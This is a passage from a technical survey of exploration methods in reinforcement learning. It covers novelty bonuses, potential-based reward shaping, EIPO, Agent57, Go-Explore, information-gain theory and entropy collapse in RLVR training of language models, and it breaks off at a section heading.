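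The comparison may still be unfair to RND. Ali Taïga and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that they used only its bonus, without the other techniques that were critical to its original results. Those techniques, such as separate discount factors, control how the bonus and the score combine, so they might have reduced the distortion. Ali Taïga and colleagues reply that the other bonuses might have benefited from them too. The original RND paper doesn't resolve this, because it tested the full method only on six hard games and not on the easy ones, where a bonus can help least.

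## Can the distortion be removed?

The policy that maximizes the combined task reward and bonus can perform poorly on the task itself. To address this, researchers have tried adjusting the bonus weight, giving the bonus in a form that cancels out, constraining the agent to maintain its task reward, and using separate policies for exploring and for performing the task.

### Tuning the weight or letting it fade

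The simplest remedy is a smaller β, but the useful range can be narrow. In their hidden-path task, Malegaonkar and colleagues got the best results at β = 0.03, and at 0.1 both networks they tested collapsed. The best value also differs between tasks. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) tried five weights for RND in each of six Atari games, so that the bonus ranged from much smaller than the score to much larger. No weight worked well in all six. A bonus about as large as the score greatly improved results in James Bond but lowered them in Yars' Revenge.

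Even the best constant β may suit only part of a training run, because an agent needs less exploration once it has found the reward. Designers therefore often lower β on a schedule, as they do with ε. *The many faces of optimism* (2008) already said that β had to fall this way. When β reaches zero, the agent trains on the task's reward alone.

It is difficult to choose how fast the bonus should decay. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) compared decay rates in a grid world of twelve rooms. At a rate of one in a million, the bonus had almost vanished before the agent found any goal, and the agent sometimes learned nothing useful. At half that rate, the bonus was still large late in training and slowed the final learning.

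Most novelty bonuses also fade by themselves, at a speed that depends on the designer's settings. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) varied this speed by changing how much each visit adds to a state's count. If each visit adds 4 instead of 1, a bonus of 1/√n is half as large after the same number of visits. The learning rate of the prediction network has a similar effect in ICM and RND.

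Evidence on whether schedules work is mixed. Chen and colleagues lowered β linearly and got better results than ordinary RND across 61 Atari games, with almost no loss in Montezuma's Revenge (2,217 points against 2,280). But in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) lowered β to zero by the middle of training in Montezuma's Revenge. Their agent did well at first, then lost much of its score as β approached zero, and never recovered. Chen and colleagues' schedule stops at a preset minimum, which may explain part of the difference. Removing the bonus in the 2025 test also removed the distortion, but the agent apparently still needed the bonus to keep reaching the rewards.

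### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that never changes the best policy, however large it is. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher for states closer to the goal. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

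[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designer also sets the potential of every final state to 0, the sum is −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change the state it starts from, so this sum gives no policy an advantage over another.

Suppose the room three steps from a goal has a potential of 0.5, the two squares on the way have 0.6 and 0.8, and γ = 0.99. Walking to the goal earns extra rewards of 0.094, 0.192 and −0.8, and their discounted sum is −0.5. Each step spent in the room earns 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005, so staying forever also has a discounted sum of −0.5. The two policies therefore differ only in the goal's own reward, so the agent should leave.

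The extra reward can still help, because it steers the agent in a promising direction early on. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent receiving it makes the same updates as one that gets no extra reward but starts with estimates based on Φ. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added reward is safe in every environment, so a designer who uses another form needs to know something about the particular task.

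### The same best policy, but different learning

The theorem covers which policy is best, not how quickly an agent finds it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, for instance by steering exploration away from useful places.

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured the effect on a 9 × 9 grid where a line of lava with one gap separates the agent from the goal. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. They trained PPO ten times with each of several extra rewards. Two were potential-based, one using the straight-line distance to the goal and the other using the shortest safe path. A third gave the agent a bonus whenever its straight-line distance to the goal shrank but deducted nothing when it grew.

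| Extra reward | Average success over training | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1 of 10 | 23% |
| Potential, straight line | 45% | 3 of 10 | 53% |
| Potential, shortest path | 84% | 0 of 10 | 29% |
| Pay for getting closer | 0% | 10 of 10 | 8% |

The last agent learned to move in loops. Stepping back and forth between two squares forever is worth up to about 2 in discounted bonuses, whereas reaching the goal is worth at most 1.

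The deaths in lava come from the rule that final states must have a potential of 0. The potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but lava squares are also final states, so their potential is 0 too. Halfway along the route, a step into the lava earns about 0.5 extra, while the best step toward the goal earns about 0.12. Over the whole episode, ending in lava and reaching the goal earn the same extra reward, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that has just begun to learn can't accurately estimate the reward for the whole episode, and it can favor the larger immediate reward.

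Even the shortest-path potential was not reliable. In a version with walls instead of lava, where the agent saw only 5 × 5 squares, the agent got stuck in loops and never learned in three of ten runs with this potential, while all ten runs without it succeeded.

### Making a novelty bonus cancel

The 1999 theorem doesn't cover novelty bonuses, because it requires Φ to be a fixed function of the state, and the bonus for the same state changes with the agent's history. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes this as a general gap between the classical guarantee for fixed signals and current systems, whose signals change as the agent learns. Novelty bonuses are also never negative, so an agent that walks in a circle collects a positive total, as it did in the lava experiment. By contrast, a short loop earns almost nothing with a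 fixed potential.

One solution, from Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, is to give the agent the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtract the discounted total. They prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged as long as the bonus does not depend on actions the agent has yet to take, a condition that ICM and RND meet.

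In its plain form, this method gives the agent positive rewards throughout the episode and a large penalty at the end. The agent may then learn to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal. Forbes and colleagues therefore tested a version that first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus. The agent had to fetch a key and open a door in a grid world, and it received a bonus for squares it had rarely visited in that episode. In the setting where the bonus distorted the task most, the agent with this version settled on a policy after 1.26 million steps, compared with 6.07 million for the ordinary bonus, and its route took 51 steps instead of 62. Without a bonus, or with the plain version, the agent never learned the task. With a smaller bonus and a lower γ, where there was less distortion to remove, the ordinary bonus led to a stable policy slightly sooner.

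The final penalty that cancels the bonuses becomes a problem in long episodes. Discounting makes a penalty at the end count for less, so it has to be larger than the original bonus. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 on the first step requires a penalty of 0.27 after 100 steps and about 2,300 after 1,000. When Forbes, Wang and colleagues tried the method on Montezuma's Revenge in 2025, these penalties prevented learning, and the agent never scored a point.

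*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) generalizes the method so that the deduction can come earlier, such as a fixed number of steps after each bonus. In the 2025 tests on Montezuma's Revenge, shorter delays worked better, and a single step worked best. But with a one-step delay, the agent receives each bonus minus slightly more than the previous one, so a steady bonus almost cancels out. The agent still scored significantly lower than with ordinary RND.

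The 2025 paper proposes a different correction, called ADOPS, which uses the separate value estimates for score and bonus that RND agents already have. If the agent estimates that jumping over a skull would earn it 2 fewer points than its usual play but 3 more in bonuses, ADOPS reduces the bonus until the jump looks slightly worse than usual play. If an action is at least as good for the score as usual play, ADOPS prevents the bonus from making it look worse. The agent can therefore keep collecting bonuses that do not interfere with the task.

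The proof assumes accurate value estimates, which an agent lacks early in training. A variant that phases in the correction did best, and it beat RND in Montezuma's Revenge with p = 0.038 over 20 runs per method. This evidence is modest because the researchers compared three versions with RND in a single game. The variant also learned faster when they halved the bonus, so RND's usual bonus weight may have been too high for this game.

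In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) object to taking back bonuses at the end of an episode, because what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. They let the potential depend on the agent's entire history, for example the number of different states it has visited during training. If this potential never falls and has an upper limit, its increases must eventually become negligible. From then on, the best policy for the combined reward is also nearly the best for the task.

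The idea was tested on Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. Rewarding a PPO agent for the car's distance from the bottom taught it to collect that reward and avoid the goal. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential removed the distortion but did not help the agent learn, perhaps because it lost reward whenever the car rolled back. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training helped the agent reach the goal sooner.

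In Mountain Car, the designer knows what progress looks like and how far it can go, but in an Atari game, a count of different screens could rise throughout training, so the guarantee might never take effect. Lidayan and colleagues also outline a version of curiosity that rewards improvement in the forward model's best accuracy on a fixed set of examples. Watching a noisy television could not raise that accuracy forever. They support this proposal only with a small numerical demonstration.

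A designer can also build an exploration bonus as a difference of potentials from the start. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) does this with a potential that depends only on the state, and its proof is close to the 1999 one.

### Requiring the agent to keep up its score

Chen and colleagues leave the bonus as it is and constrain the policy instead. Their method, EIPO (extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization), looks for the policy with the highest sum of task reward and bonus among those that earn the maximum possible task reward. Since that maximum is unknown, EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses its performance as the standard.

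A number m, called a multiplier, enforces the constraint. The mixed policy trains on

(1 + m)·r_ext + β·r_int

so the bonus has an effective weight of β/(1 + m). Raising m from 0.5 to 4, for example, reduces this weight from 0.67β to 0.2β. EIPO adjusts m during training by

m ← m − c·[J(mixed) − J(task only)]

where J is the task reward a policy is expected to earn and c is a small step size. If the mixed policy would earn 10 points and the task-only policy 12, the bracket is −2, so m rises and the bonus matters less. If exploration helps the mixed policy earn more, m falls.

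The two policies take turns playing. While one plays, the other learns from the experience it collects, and they switch when their objective stops improving. This reduces the experience needed, but it works only if the policies remain similar, because PPO cannot learn reliably from the actions of a very different policy.

Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO on a small map with a goal at the top, and the agent earned 1 point for every step it spent there. A corridor at the bottom contained dots that moved to random places each episode, so RND kept rewarding the agent for looking at them. In five runs per method, the dots drew the RND agent away from the goal, and it did worse than an agent with no bonus, while EIPO did best. EIPO's multiplier fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps. EIPO thus switched from exploring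 to collecting reward without a designer having to schedule the change by hand.

They then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game and about 49 million frames per run (twice that for Montezuma's Revenge). Their main measure is the probability that a run with one method outscores a run with another on the same game. RND's probability of beating PPO without a bonus was 0.49 (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so it had no measurable advantage. EIPO's was 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67). EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of beating RND with a fading β, which suggests that adjusting the weight to each game is better than using one schedule for all.

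The constraint accounts for only part of EIPO's gain. EIPO also rescales the game's rewards, which the ordinary RND agent does not. When Chen and colleagues tested RND with the same rescaling, it made a clear difference to the average scores in some games.

| Game | No bonus | RND | Rescaled RND | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,485 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 15,352 |
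| Elevator Action | 45,704 | 9,778 | 12,121 | 48,303 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 50,798 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 4,929 |
| Double Dunk | −1.3 | 18.0 | −1.1 | −1.9 |

In James Bond, rescaling alone repaired nearly all the damage from the bonus. In Elevator Action and Star Gunner, most of the improvement came with EIPO. In Gopher and Double Dunk, RND helped a great deal, but rescaling removed the benefit and EIPO did not restore it.

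Chen and colleagues write that EIPO matches or improves on RND in the 30 games where RND beats PPO. They cite average scores, as ratios to PPO's, of 436 for EIPO and 385 for RND. Montezuma's Revenge dominates both averages because PPO scored only 0.2 there, which makes the ratios enormous. The medians are 1.13 for EIPO and 1.22 for RND. Choosing games where RND did well favours RND, but the medians don't suggest that EIPO keeps all of RND's benefit.

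The results were weaker with ICM, which Chen and colleagues tested on six Atari games without changing EIPO's settings. EIPO matched ICM where ICM helped, but only partly closed the gap in some games where ICM hurt. In Kaboom, for example, the agent earns a large ICM bonus for dying because the screen then flashes in bright colours. In Enduro, EIPO could not suppress the bonus enough and performed poorly. The starting value of m and the step size may need tuning for each type of bonus, in which case EIPO would replace one tuning problem with another.

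### Separate policies for exploring and performing

A designer can also train one policy to explore using the bonus and evaluate a separate policy that never receives it. *The many faces of optimism* proposed keeping separate value estimates for the task's reward and the bonus, so that the agent could stop exploring at any moment by ignoring the bonus estimate. The 2021 paper on decoupled reinforcement learning trains separate policies for exploring and for performing the task.

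Chen and colleagues adapted this approach to RND on Atari by penalizing the exploring policy for differing from the task-only policy. Without EIPO's constraint, this did no better against PPO than rescaled RND did. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because the task-only policy finds no reward there to learn from, so staying close to it keeps the explorer from going far. The test therefore provides little evidence about explorers that are free to behave differently.

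*Never Give Up* (2020) allows that freedom by training a family of policies, each with its own β. One has β = 0 and learns only from the game's score. The others receive a bonus that never fades completely, so they keep exploring throughout training. A single network learns all the policies and takes β as an input. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) explains that the family is meant to achieve a high score for the policy that exploits what the agent has learned.

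In the room near the goal, a policy with β = 0 gains nothing by waiting, however large a bonus the other policies receive. It can still learn from the experience they collect, including the value of a key that one of them finds.

Each policy can also have its own discount factor, γ. A policy that receives no bonus can use a high γ without making any distortion worse. *Agent57* (2020), the successor to Never Give Up, uses γ = 0.9999 for the policy with β = 0, so rewards thousands of steps away still matter. The most exploratory policies use about 0.99, since their bonuses arrive often. Most of the 32 values of β lie near 0 or near the maximum, so some policies explore heavily and others concentrate on the score.

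Agent57 also has a controller that chooses which policies play. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), the controller bases this choice on the returns the policies earn per episode. If exploring lowers the score in a game, the controller can choose policies with a small β more often. It can also change its choice during training in response to results, which a fixed schedule cannot do.

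In 2020, Agent57 became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to score above the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set, including Pitfall! and Montezuma's Revenge. It needed nearly 80 billion frames, about 400 times as many as Ali Taïga and colleagues used for each run in their comparison of bonuses. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* started from Agent57 and reduced the number of frames needed to beat the human benchmark to about 400 million.

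These results show that novelty bonuses are compatible with high scores on both easy and hard games. But they don't isolate the effect of separating the policies, because Agent57 also had a powerful base agent, a controller and far more gameplay to learn from than most of its competitors. The β = 0 policy also depends on the experience the exploring policies collect, so it gets little useful experience if they spend their time in front of a noisy television.

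Separating the policies also does not make exploration safe. The explorers may still seek out danger, as the RND agents did with the skulls, even if the policy designers eventually use has never received a bonus.

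## What can an agent miss while it pursues novelty?

Even with separate policies, an agent can learn only from what it finds while exploring. An agent that explores for a bonus can miss large parts of its environment, even when the environment has no noise.

### Two corridors

*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) suggests that agents with novelty bonuses fail on hard games partly because of a problem called detachment. A novelty bonus shrinks as the agent collects it. If the agent leaves a promising area half explored, little remains of the bonuses that led it there, so it may never go back.

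Suppose an agent starts each episode between two 20-square corridors, with a treasure at the far end of the western one. Each square gives a bonus of 1/√n on the nth visit. By chance, the agent first makes 100 trips into the western corridor's first ten squares, which then give about 0.1 each. A few random steps take it east, where every square still gives 1, so it switches. After 100 trips to the end of the eastern corridor, its squares also give about 0.1 each.

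With γ = 0.9, another trip east is worth about 0.88 in discounted bonuses, and the ten familiar squares in the west are worth 0.65. The ten squares beyond them would add 2.27, but the agent has never entered those squares, so its estimates don't include them and it goes east again.

An agent with a perfect memory would soon return to the western corridor, because the eastern bonuses keep falling and after about 80 more trips the west would look better again. Strehl and Littman's algorithm would return even sooner, because it plans with a bonus for every action in its table, including the untried step from the tenth western square to the eleventh. But after long training on the eastern corridor, a neural network may no longer produce the right actions in the western one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The agent then has to relearn the route with bonuses only a tenth of their original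 size.

Ecoffet and colleagues doubt that simple remedies would work. If the bonus grew back over time, the agent could detach again. Retraining the network on old experience would require storing a very large amount of it, which can make training unstable.

### Losing the way back

An agent that remembers a promising place still has to get back to it. Most agents with novelty bonuses rely on random actions to find anything new, and those same actions can keep them from getting back. Ecoffet and colleagues call this problem derailment.

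Suppose an agent with two actions must take exactly 200 correct steps to reach the edge of what it knows, and then three steps that go against its current policy. If it departs from its policy with probability p at every step, it succeeds with probability

(1 − p)²⁰⁰·p³

With the best choice of p, about 0.015, the agent succeeds only once in about 6 million attempts. If it could make the journey without random actions and then act completely at random, it would succeed once in eight attempts.

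Lowering ε during training does not solve the problem, because by the time ε is low enough for the agent to reach a given state reliably, it hardly explores from there. An entropy bonus also encourages the same amount of randomness everywhere. A policy could in principle be confident in familiar states and undecided in new ones, but Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *First return, then explore*, point out that neural networks are often overconfident about unfamiliar inputs.

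Their evidence for derailment comes from a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf. An agent with a count-based bonus never succeeded in 2 billion frames. In all 20 runs the researchers analysed, it touched the object and at some point gripped it from both sides. In 18 of them, it gripped the object less than a tenth as often as it touched it, although the grip was among the states with the highest bonuses. The agent clearly had trouble returning to a state it had found. Random actions may have been the cause, but gripping is also hard to learn, and the researchers did not test the agent with less randomness on the way back to the grip.

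### Return first, then explore

Ecoffet and colleagues designed an algorithm, Go-Explore, to avoid both detachment and derailment. It groups similar states into cells and keeps an archive of every cell it has found, with the best known sequence of actions for getting there. It then repeats four steps:

1. It chooses a cell from the archive, usually favouring those it has seldom visited.
2. It returns to that cell without adding random actions.
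3. It explores from there. In the Atari experiments it usually takes up to 100 random actions, with a 95% chance of repeating the previous one each time.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps, it replaces the stored sequence.

In the 2021 Atari experiments without game-specific knowledge, the algorithm chooses a cell with probability proportional to 1/√(n + 1), where n is the number of exploration rounds that have visited it. This is almost the formula for a count-based bonus, but the algorithm uses it only to choose where to start exploring and never adds it to the reward. A cell with 99 visits still has a tenth of the weight of a new one. In the corridor example, the tenth western square would therefore stay in the archive, and the algorithm would eventually explore from it.

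The original version returns to a cell by restoring a saved state of the simulator, and it explores without a neural network. This produces a fixed sequence of button presses, which would soon fail in a game with sticky actions. A second phase therefore trains a policy with PPO, using the best sequences as demonstrations. The policy starts near the end of a sequence and learns to score at least as well as the demonstration from there. The starting point then moves back step by step to the beginning of the game. Training in this phase and the final tests both include random variation throughout.

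The table gives average scores for the final policies. "Handmade" cells use knowledge of the game, such as the room number and the player's position.

| Version | How it returns | Cells | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Restores the simulator | Shrunken images | 43,763 | No reward found |
| 2019 | Restores the simulator | Handmade | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| 2021 | Restores the simulator | Shrunken images | 43,791 | 6,954 |
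| 2021 | Restores the simulator | Handmade | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| 2021 | Uses a trained policy | Handmade | 97,728 | 20,093 |

RND averaged 8,152 in Montezuma's Revenge and −3 in Pitfall!, but it had to train with sticky actions throughout and could not restore the simulator. Go-Explore also used more frames. Its second phase alone took more than 4 billion per run in 2019 and at least 10 billion in 2021, compared with almost 2 billion for RND.

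The trained policy in the last row had to travel through the game under sticky actions, so Go-Explore can succeed without restoring the simulator. However, that version used handmade cells, and every version in the table either restores the simulator or uses handmade cells. Agent57 had also passed the human benchmark in both games using bonuses, which suggests that detachment and derailment need not prevent an agent from succeeding. Ecoffet and colleagues object that Agent57's tests were mostly deterministic and therefore easier.

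### The price of resets and handmade cells

Exploring by restoring the simulator to saved states can favor routes that work only by luck. In an example from Ecoffet and colleagues, an agent has to cross a busy highway, either on foot or by a bridge some distance away. If the simulator repeats the same traffic every time, Go-Explore will eventually find a sequence of steps that gets the agent across on foot. This route is shorter, so it replaces the bridge route in the archive. No policy can reliably cross on foot when the traffic varies, so the second phase has nothing useful to learn from.

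The version with a trained policy is less likely to have this problem, because the agent has to repeat the journey each time, and a crossing that succeeded by luck would usually fail when repeated. The policy follows the chain of cells that led to its destination and earns a reward as it reaches them. If it takes too long to reach the next cell, the algorithm makes its actions more random. Once the policy had become somewhat skilled, it also explored better than random actions did, and it eventually discovered more than four times as many new cells.

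How Go-Explore groups states matters as much as how it returns to them. The 2019 version shrank each screen to 11 × 8 pixels with eight shades of grey and treated screens that then looked identical as the same cell. In Pitfall!, many different places look almost alike, and the algorithm found only about 22 rooms and no reward. It found all 255 rooms when cells were based on the room number and the player's position. The 2021 version chose the image size and number of shades automatically as it explored, and that was enough to score slightly above the average human.

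The Go-Explore papers did not test how much of the gain came from exploring after the return. In *First Go, then Post-Explore*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2022) compared the same algorithm with and without this step, using a trained policy for the return. Agents that took random actions after reaching their goal learned to reach more of the environment in three small grid worlds and two simulated control tasks. The step therefore helps by itself, at least in small environments, although in the control tasks the advantage disappeared late in training, when both versions could reach nearly everything.

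Other researchers have tried to replace the handmade rules. In *Intelligent Go-Explore*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2024) consider such rules slow to write and often impossible to specify in advance. They have a language model choose which state to return to, what to do there, and which new states to keep. With GPT-4, their agent solved all 100 test problems in a number puzzle and needed about 71% less time than the next best method, an ordinary search. The agent still relied on restoring earlier states. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) criticizes the language model's notion of a "promising" state as ill-defined and proposes a more structured estimate of a state's value.

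*SENSEI* (2025) keeps the bonus but changes its weight during an episode. The agent receives one reward for reaching interesting states and another for uncertainty. The weight on uncertainty stays low until the agent reaches a sufficiently interesting state, then rises so the agent explores from there. This gives an ordinary policy some of Go-Explore's two-stage behaviour without an archive.

### Saving the keys

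Burda and colleagues describe a different kind of gap in RND's exploration of Montezuma's Revenge. To finish the first level, the player has to enter a room behind two locked doors. The level has six doors and four keys, and any key opens any door but works only once. The player therefore has to leave two other doors shut, although they are easier to find and opening them earns points immediately.

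RND's bonus does little to encourage an agent to save keys instead of spending them on easy doors. Suppose the final room is 500 steps away when the agent reaches an easy door. RND used γ = 0.99 for the bonus, so a bonus in that room counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%, of its size. The agent also cannot include that bonus in its estimates until it has visited the room. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the points the agent gave up, and that the agent rarely saved them by accident. They conclude that RND can handle local exploration, such as whether to touch an object, but not exploration that requires coordinated decisions over a long time.

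Go-Explore's archive reduces the harm of using a key early. With handmade cells, being in a room while holding two keys is a different cell from being there with none, so the algorithm can open a door and later return to the moment before it did. In 2019, every exploration run with these cells finished at least seven levels, while 57 of 100 runs with cells made from shrunken images finished the first level.

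### An alarm and a display

The keys are a problem partly because the agent fails to find the best plan. In October 2026, Viteri and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether an agent that maximized its bonus perfectly would also gather the most informative experience.

The main example is again the machine with the alarm. The agent can either inspect, which gets it the report but loses the display, or play, which keeps the display but skips the report. In both cases, it then observes the display and the alarm in turn.

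Viteri and colleagues compare the two choices by the records they produce. One way of acting is at least as informative as another if its record, plus some coin flips, is enough to imitate the other's record accurately in every possible world. An agent that inspected can imitate the record of one that played, because it has seen the same alarm and knows the odds for the display, so it can generate those symbols itself. An agent that played cannot imitate the report, because the alarm may still ring later however long it has been silent. Any method of guessing will therefore be wrong at least half the time in some possible world.

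The count-based bonus nevertheless favours the display. Every observation is one of four symbols, 0 to 3, and the bonus is 1/√N, where N is a pseudo-count equal to one more than the number of times the symbol has already appeared. Suppose the alarm stays silent for 100 steps. After an inspection, both the alarm and the dead display show only 0, and the bonuses add up to about

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√100 ≈ 19

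An agent that plays can keep pressing the button that produces 2 or 3 with equal probability. It sees about 49 zeros, 25 twos and 25 threes, plus one symbol at startup. The bonuses add up to 12.6 for the zeros, 8.6 for the twos and 8.6 for the threes, or about 30 in total. The agent gains 11 points of bonus just by seeing a wider mix of symbols.

Over an unlimited run, both totals grow to infinity, so neither choice scores higher under the objective. The proof for fixed periods of 64 steps or more applies to this way of counting symbols, and counting something else could give a different result.

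Rewards for surprise also favour the display at every discount factor below 1, and so does empowerment, which measures how much influence the agent's actions have on what it will observe later. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and a future observation. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, define mutual information as

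I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

which is how much knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. With the display on, the agent can choose between two groups of symbols, so its influence on the display is 1 bit. It has no influence on the alarm or on a dead display. Playing therefore earns half a bit per step on average and inspecting earns nothing, so the agent gives up the answer to keep its control.

Experiments with empowerment have had mixed results. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), a simulated agent rewarded only for empowerment explored poorly and did not get through a narrow passage that agents with other rewards crossed. But in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) found that only empowerment and entropy were consistently correlated with how far people got in exploring. The correlation does not show that people were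 seeking control, since getting further may give them more control.

### When rewarding information works

A reward for information gain does lead the agent to inspect the machine if the agent has a fixed number of steps or discounts later rewards. Otherwise, inspecting has no advantage over playing. Viteri and colleagues assume that the alarm has a one-in-two chance of never ringing, a one-in-four chance of ringing at the first opportunity, one in eight at the second, and so on. The total uncertainty is 2 bits, and an agent that plays also gains 2 bits in the long run, because each silent step makes a later alarm less likely. After ten silent opportunities, the chance that the alarm will still ring is 1 in 1,025.

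On average, then, the playing agent soon catches up. Viteri and colleagues still rank it as permanently less informed because they require accuracy in every possible world, including those where the alarm rings after an extremely long silence. Someone who cares only about average accuracy could reasonably consider the loss small.

With finitely many possible worlds, each with some initial probability, the average and worst-case standards agree. Viteri and colleagues' theorem then guarantees that, without discounting, a more informative policy earns a larger total reward for information. If one policy is informative enough to imitate all the others, only policies of that kind maximize the reward. Such a policy does not always exist. For example, an agent that can read only one of two hidden bits has to miss the other.

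The theorem holds because the rewards for information add up to the initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that remains at the end, whatever the order of the discoveries. Other rewards for changes in belief do not have this property. Suppose an agent can learn four hidden coin flips all at once, or only three of them, one at a time. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 bits for the second. A reward equal to the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities is 1.875 for the first option and 3 for the second (1 for each flip), so an agent maximizing it will choose to learn three flips instead of four.

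All these results are about ideal agents that know the possible worlds, calculate the probabilities exactly and find the best policy. Viteri and colleagues did not train any agents. A real agent may learn from episodes before it has found the best policy for its bonus, so it could know more than the theory suggests. It may also do worse, because it has to estimate information gain with an imperfect model. An exact calculation gives no bonus for random events whose odds the agent already knows, but in *From Curiosity to Competence*, an agent that estimated information gain with a learned world model kept returning to walls that moved at random.

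## Do these methods help in training language models?

Most of the agents described so far began with no information about their environment. A language model begins reinforcement learning after training on a large amount of text, so it already tends to favor plausible next steps in a proof or program. This affects how it explores and what a novelty bonus can add.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The text so far is the state, and the next token is the action. Developers often train models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is sparse because it usually comes only at the end of a long answer. A common algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a relative of PPO that needs no value network:

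1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, drawing each token at random from its own probabilities.
2. A program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely, and the tokens of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

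If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

The random draw in step 1 is the only source of exploration in this procedure. Designers adjust it with the sampling temperature τ, which works as in Boltzmann exploration, with the network's score for each token in place of a value estimate. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% at τ = 1. At τ = 1.5 the probabilities are about 79%, 17% and 4%, and at τ = 0.6 they are about 98%, 2% and 0.05%.

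Sampling from a language model is a much better informed way to explore than ε-greedy, because it mostly chooses among continuations to which the model assigns high probability. With ε = 0.1, ε-greedy would pick about 100 tokens of a 1,000-token answer without regard to meaning, which would ruin almost any proof. However, sampling from the model rarely finds solutions that depend on unlikely steps. If a solution needs three steps that each have a probability of 1%, the model takes all three about once in a million attempts.

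Developers can also sample more answers per problem. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), based on about 120,000 hours of computation on H200 chips, found that this was essential for finding rare successes on hard problems. The best number of answers per problem grew with the computing budget and then levelled off.

### Entropy collapse

Training reinforces answers that succeed, which concentrates the model's probabilities and makes its later answers less varied. Researchers track this with the policy's entropy, averaged over all the tokens the model writes, and call a severe drop "entropy collapse". In one run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. If the entropy was calculated with the natural logarithm, as is usual, this is like going from 95% to 99% certainty in a choice between two tokens.

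A model with very low entropy gives nearly the same answer every time, so its answers to a problem tend to be all right or all wrong. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) gives the expected variance of the rewards in a group of g answers as

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

where p is the probability of a correct answer. With g = 8, the variance is 0.22 at p = 0.5 but only 0.009 at p = 0.01. Once the rewards stop varying, GRPO has nothing to learn from.

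A model should become more certain as it improves, so a fall in entropy is not always a fault. *Long-MDR* (2026) therefore diagnoses collapse only when entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising. It then resumes training from an earlier copy of the model with a stronger entropy bonus. High entropy can also be a bad sign. In the unstable runs studied in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026), entropy rose sharply as the reward collapsed.

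The loss of variety also spreads between problems. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared models during training with the base model, which is the same model before this training. Answers became less varied even on problems the model had never solved. Those problems give no reward signal, so the loss apparently spread from problems the model could solve. The model being trained solved problems faster at first, but eventually it had solved fewer of the training problems than the base model did with the same number of attempts.

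### One try or many

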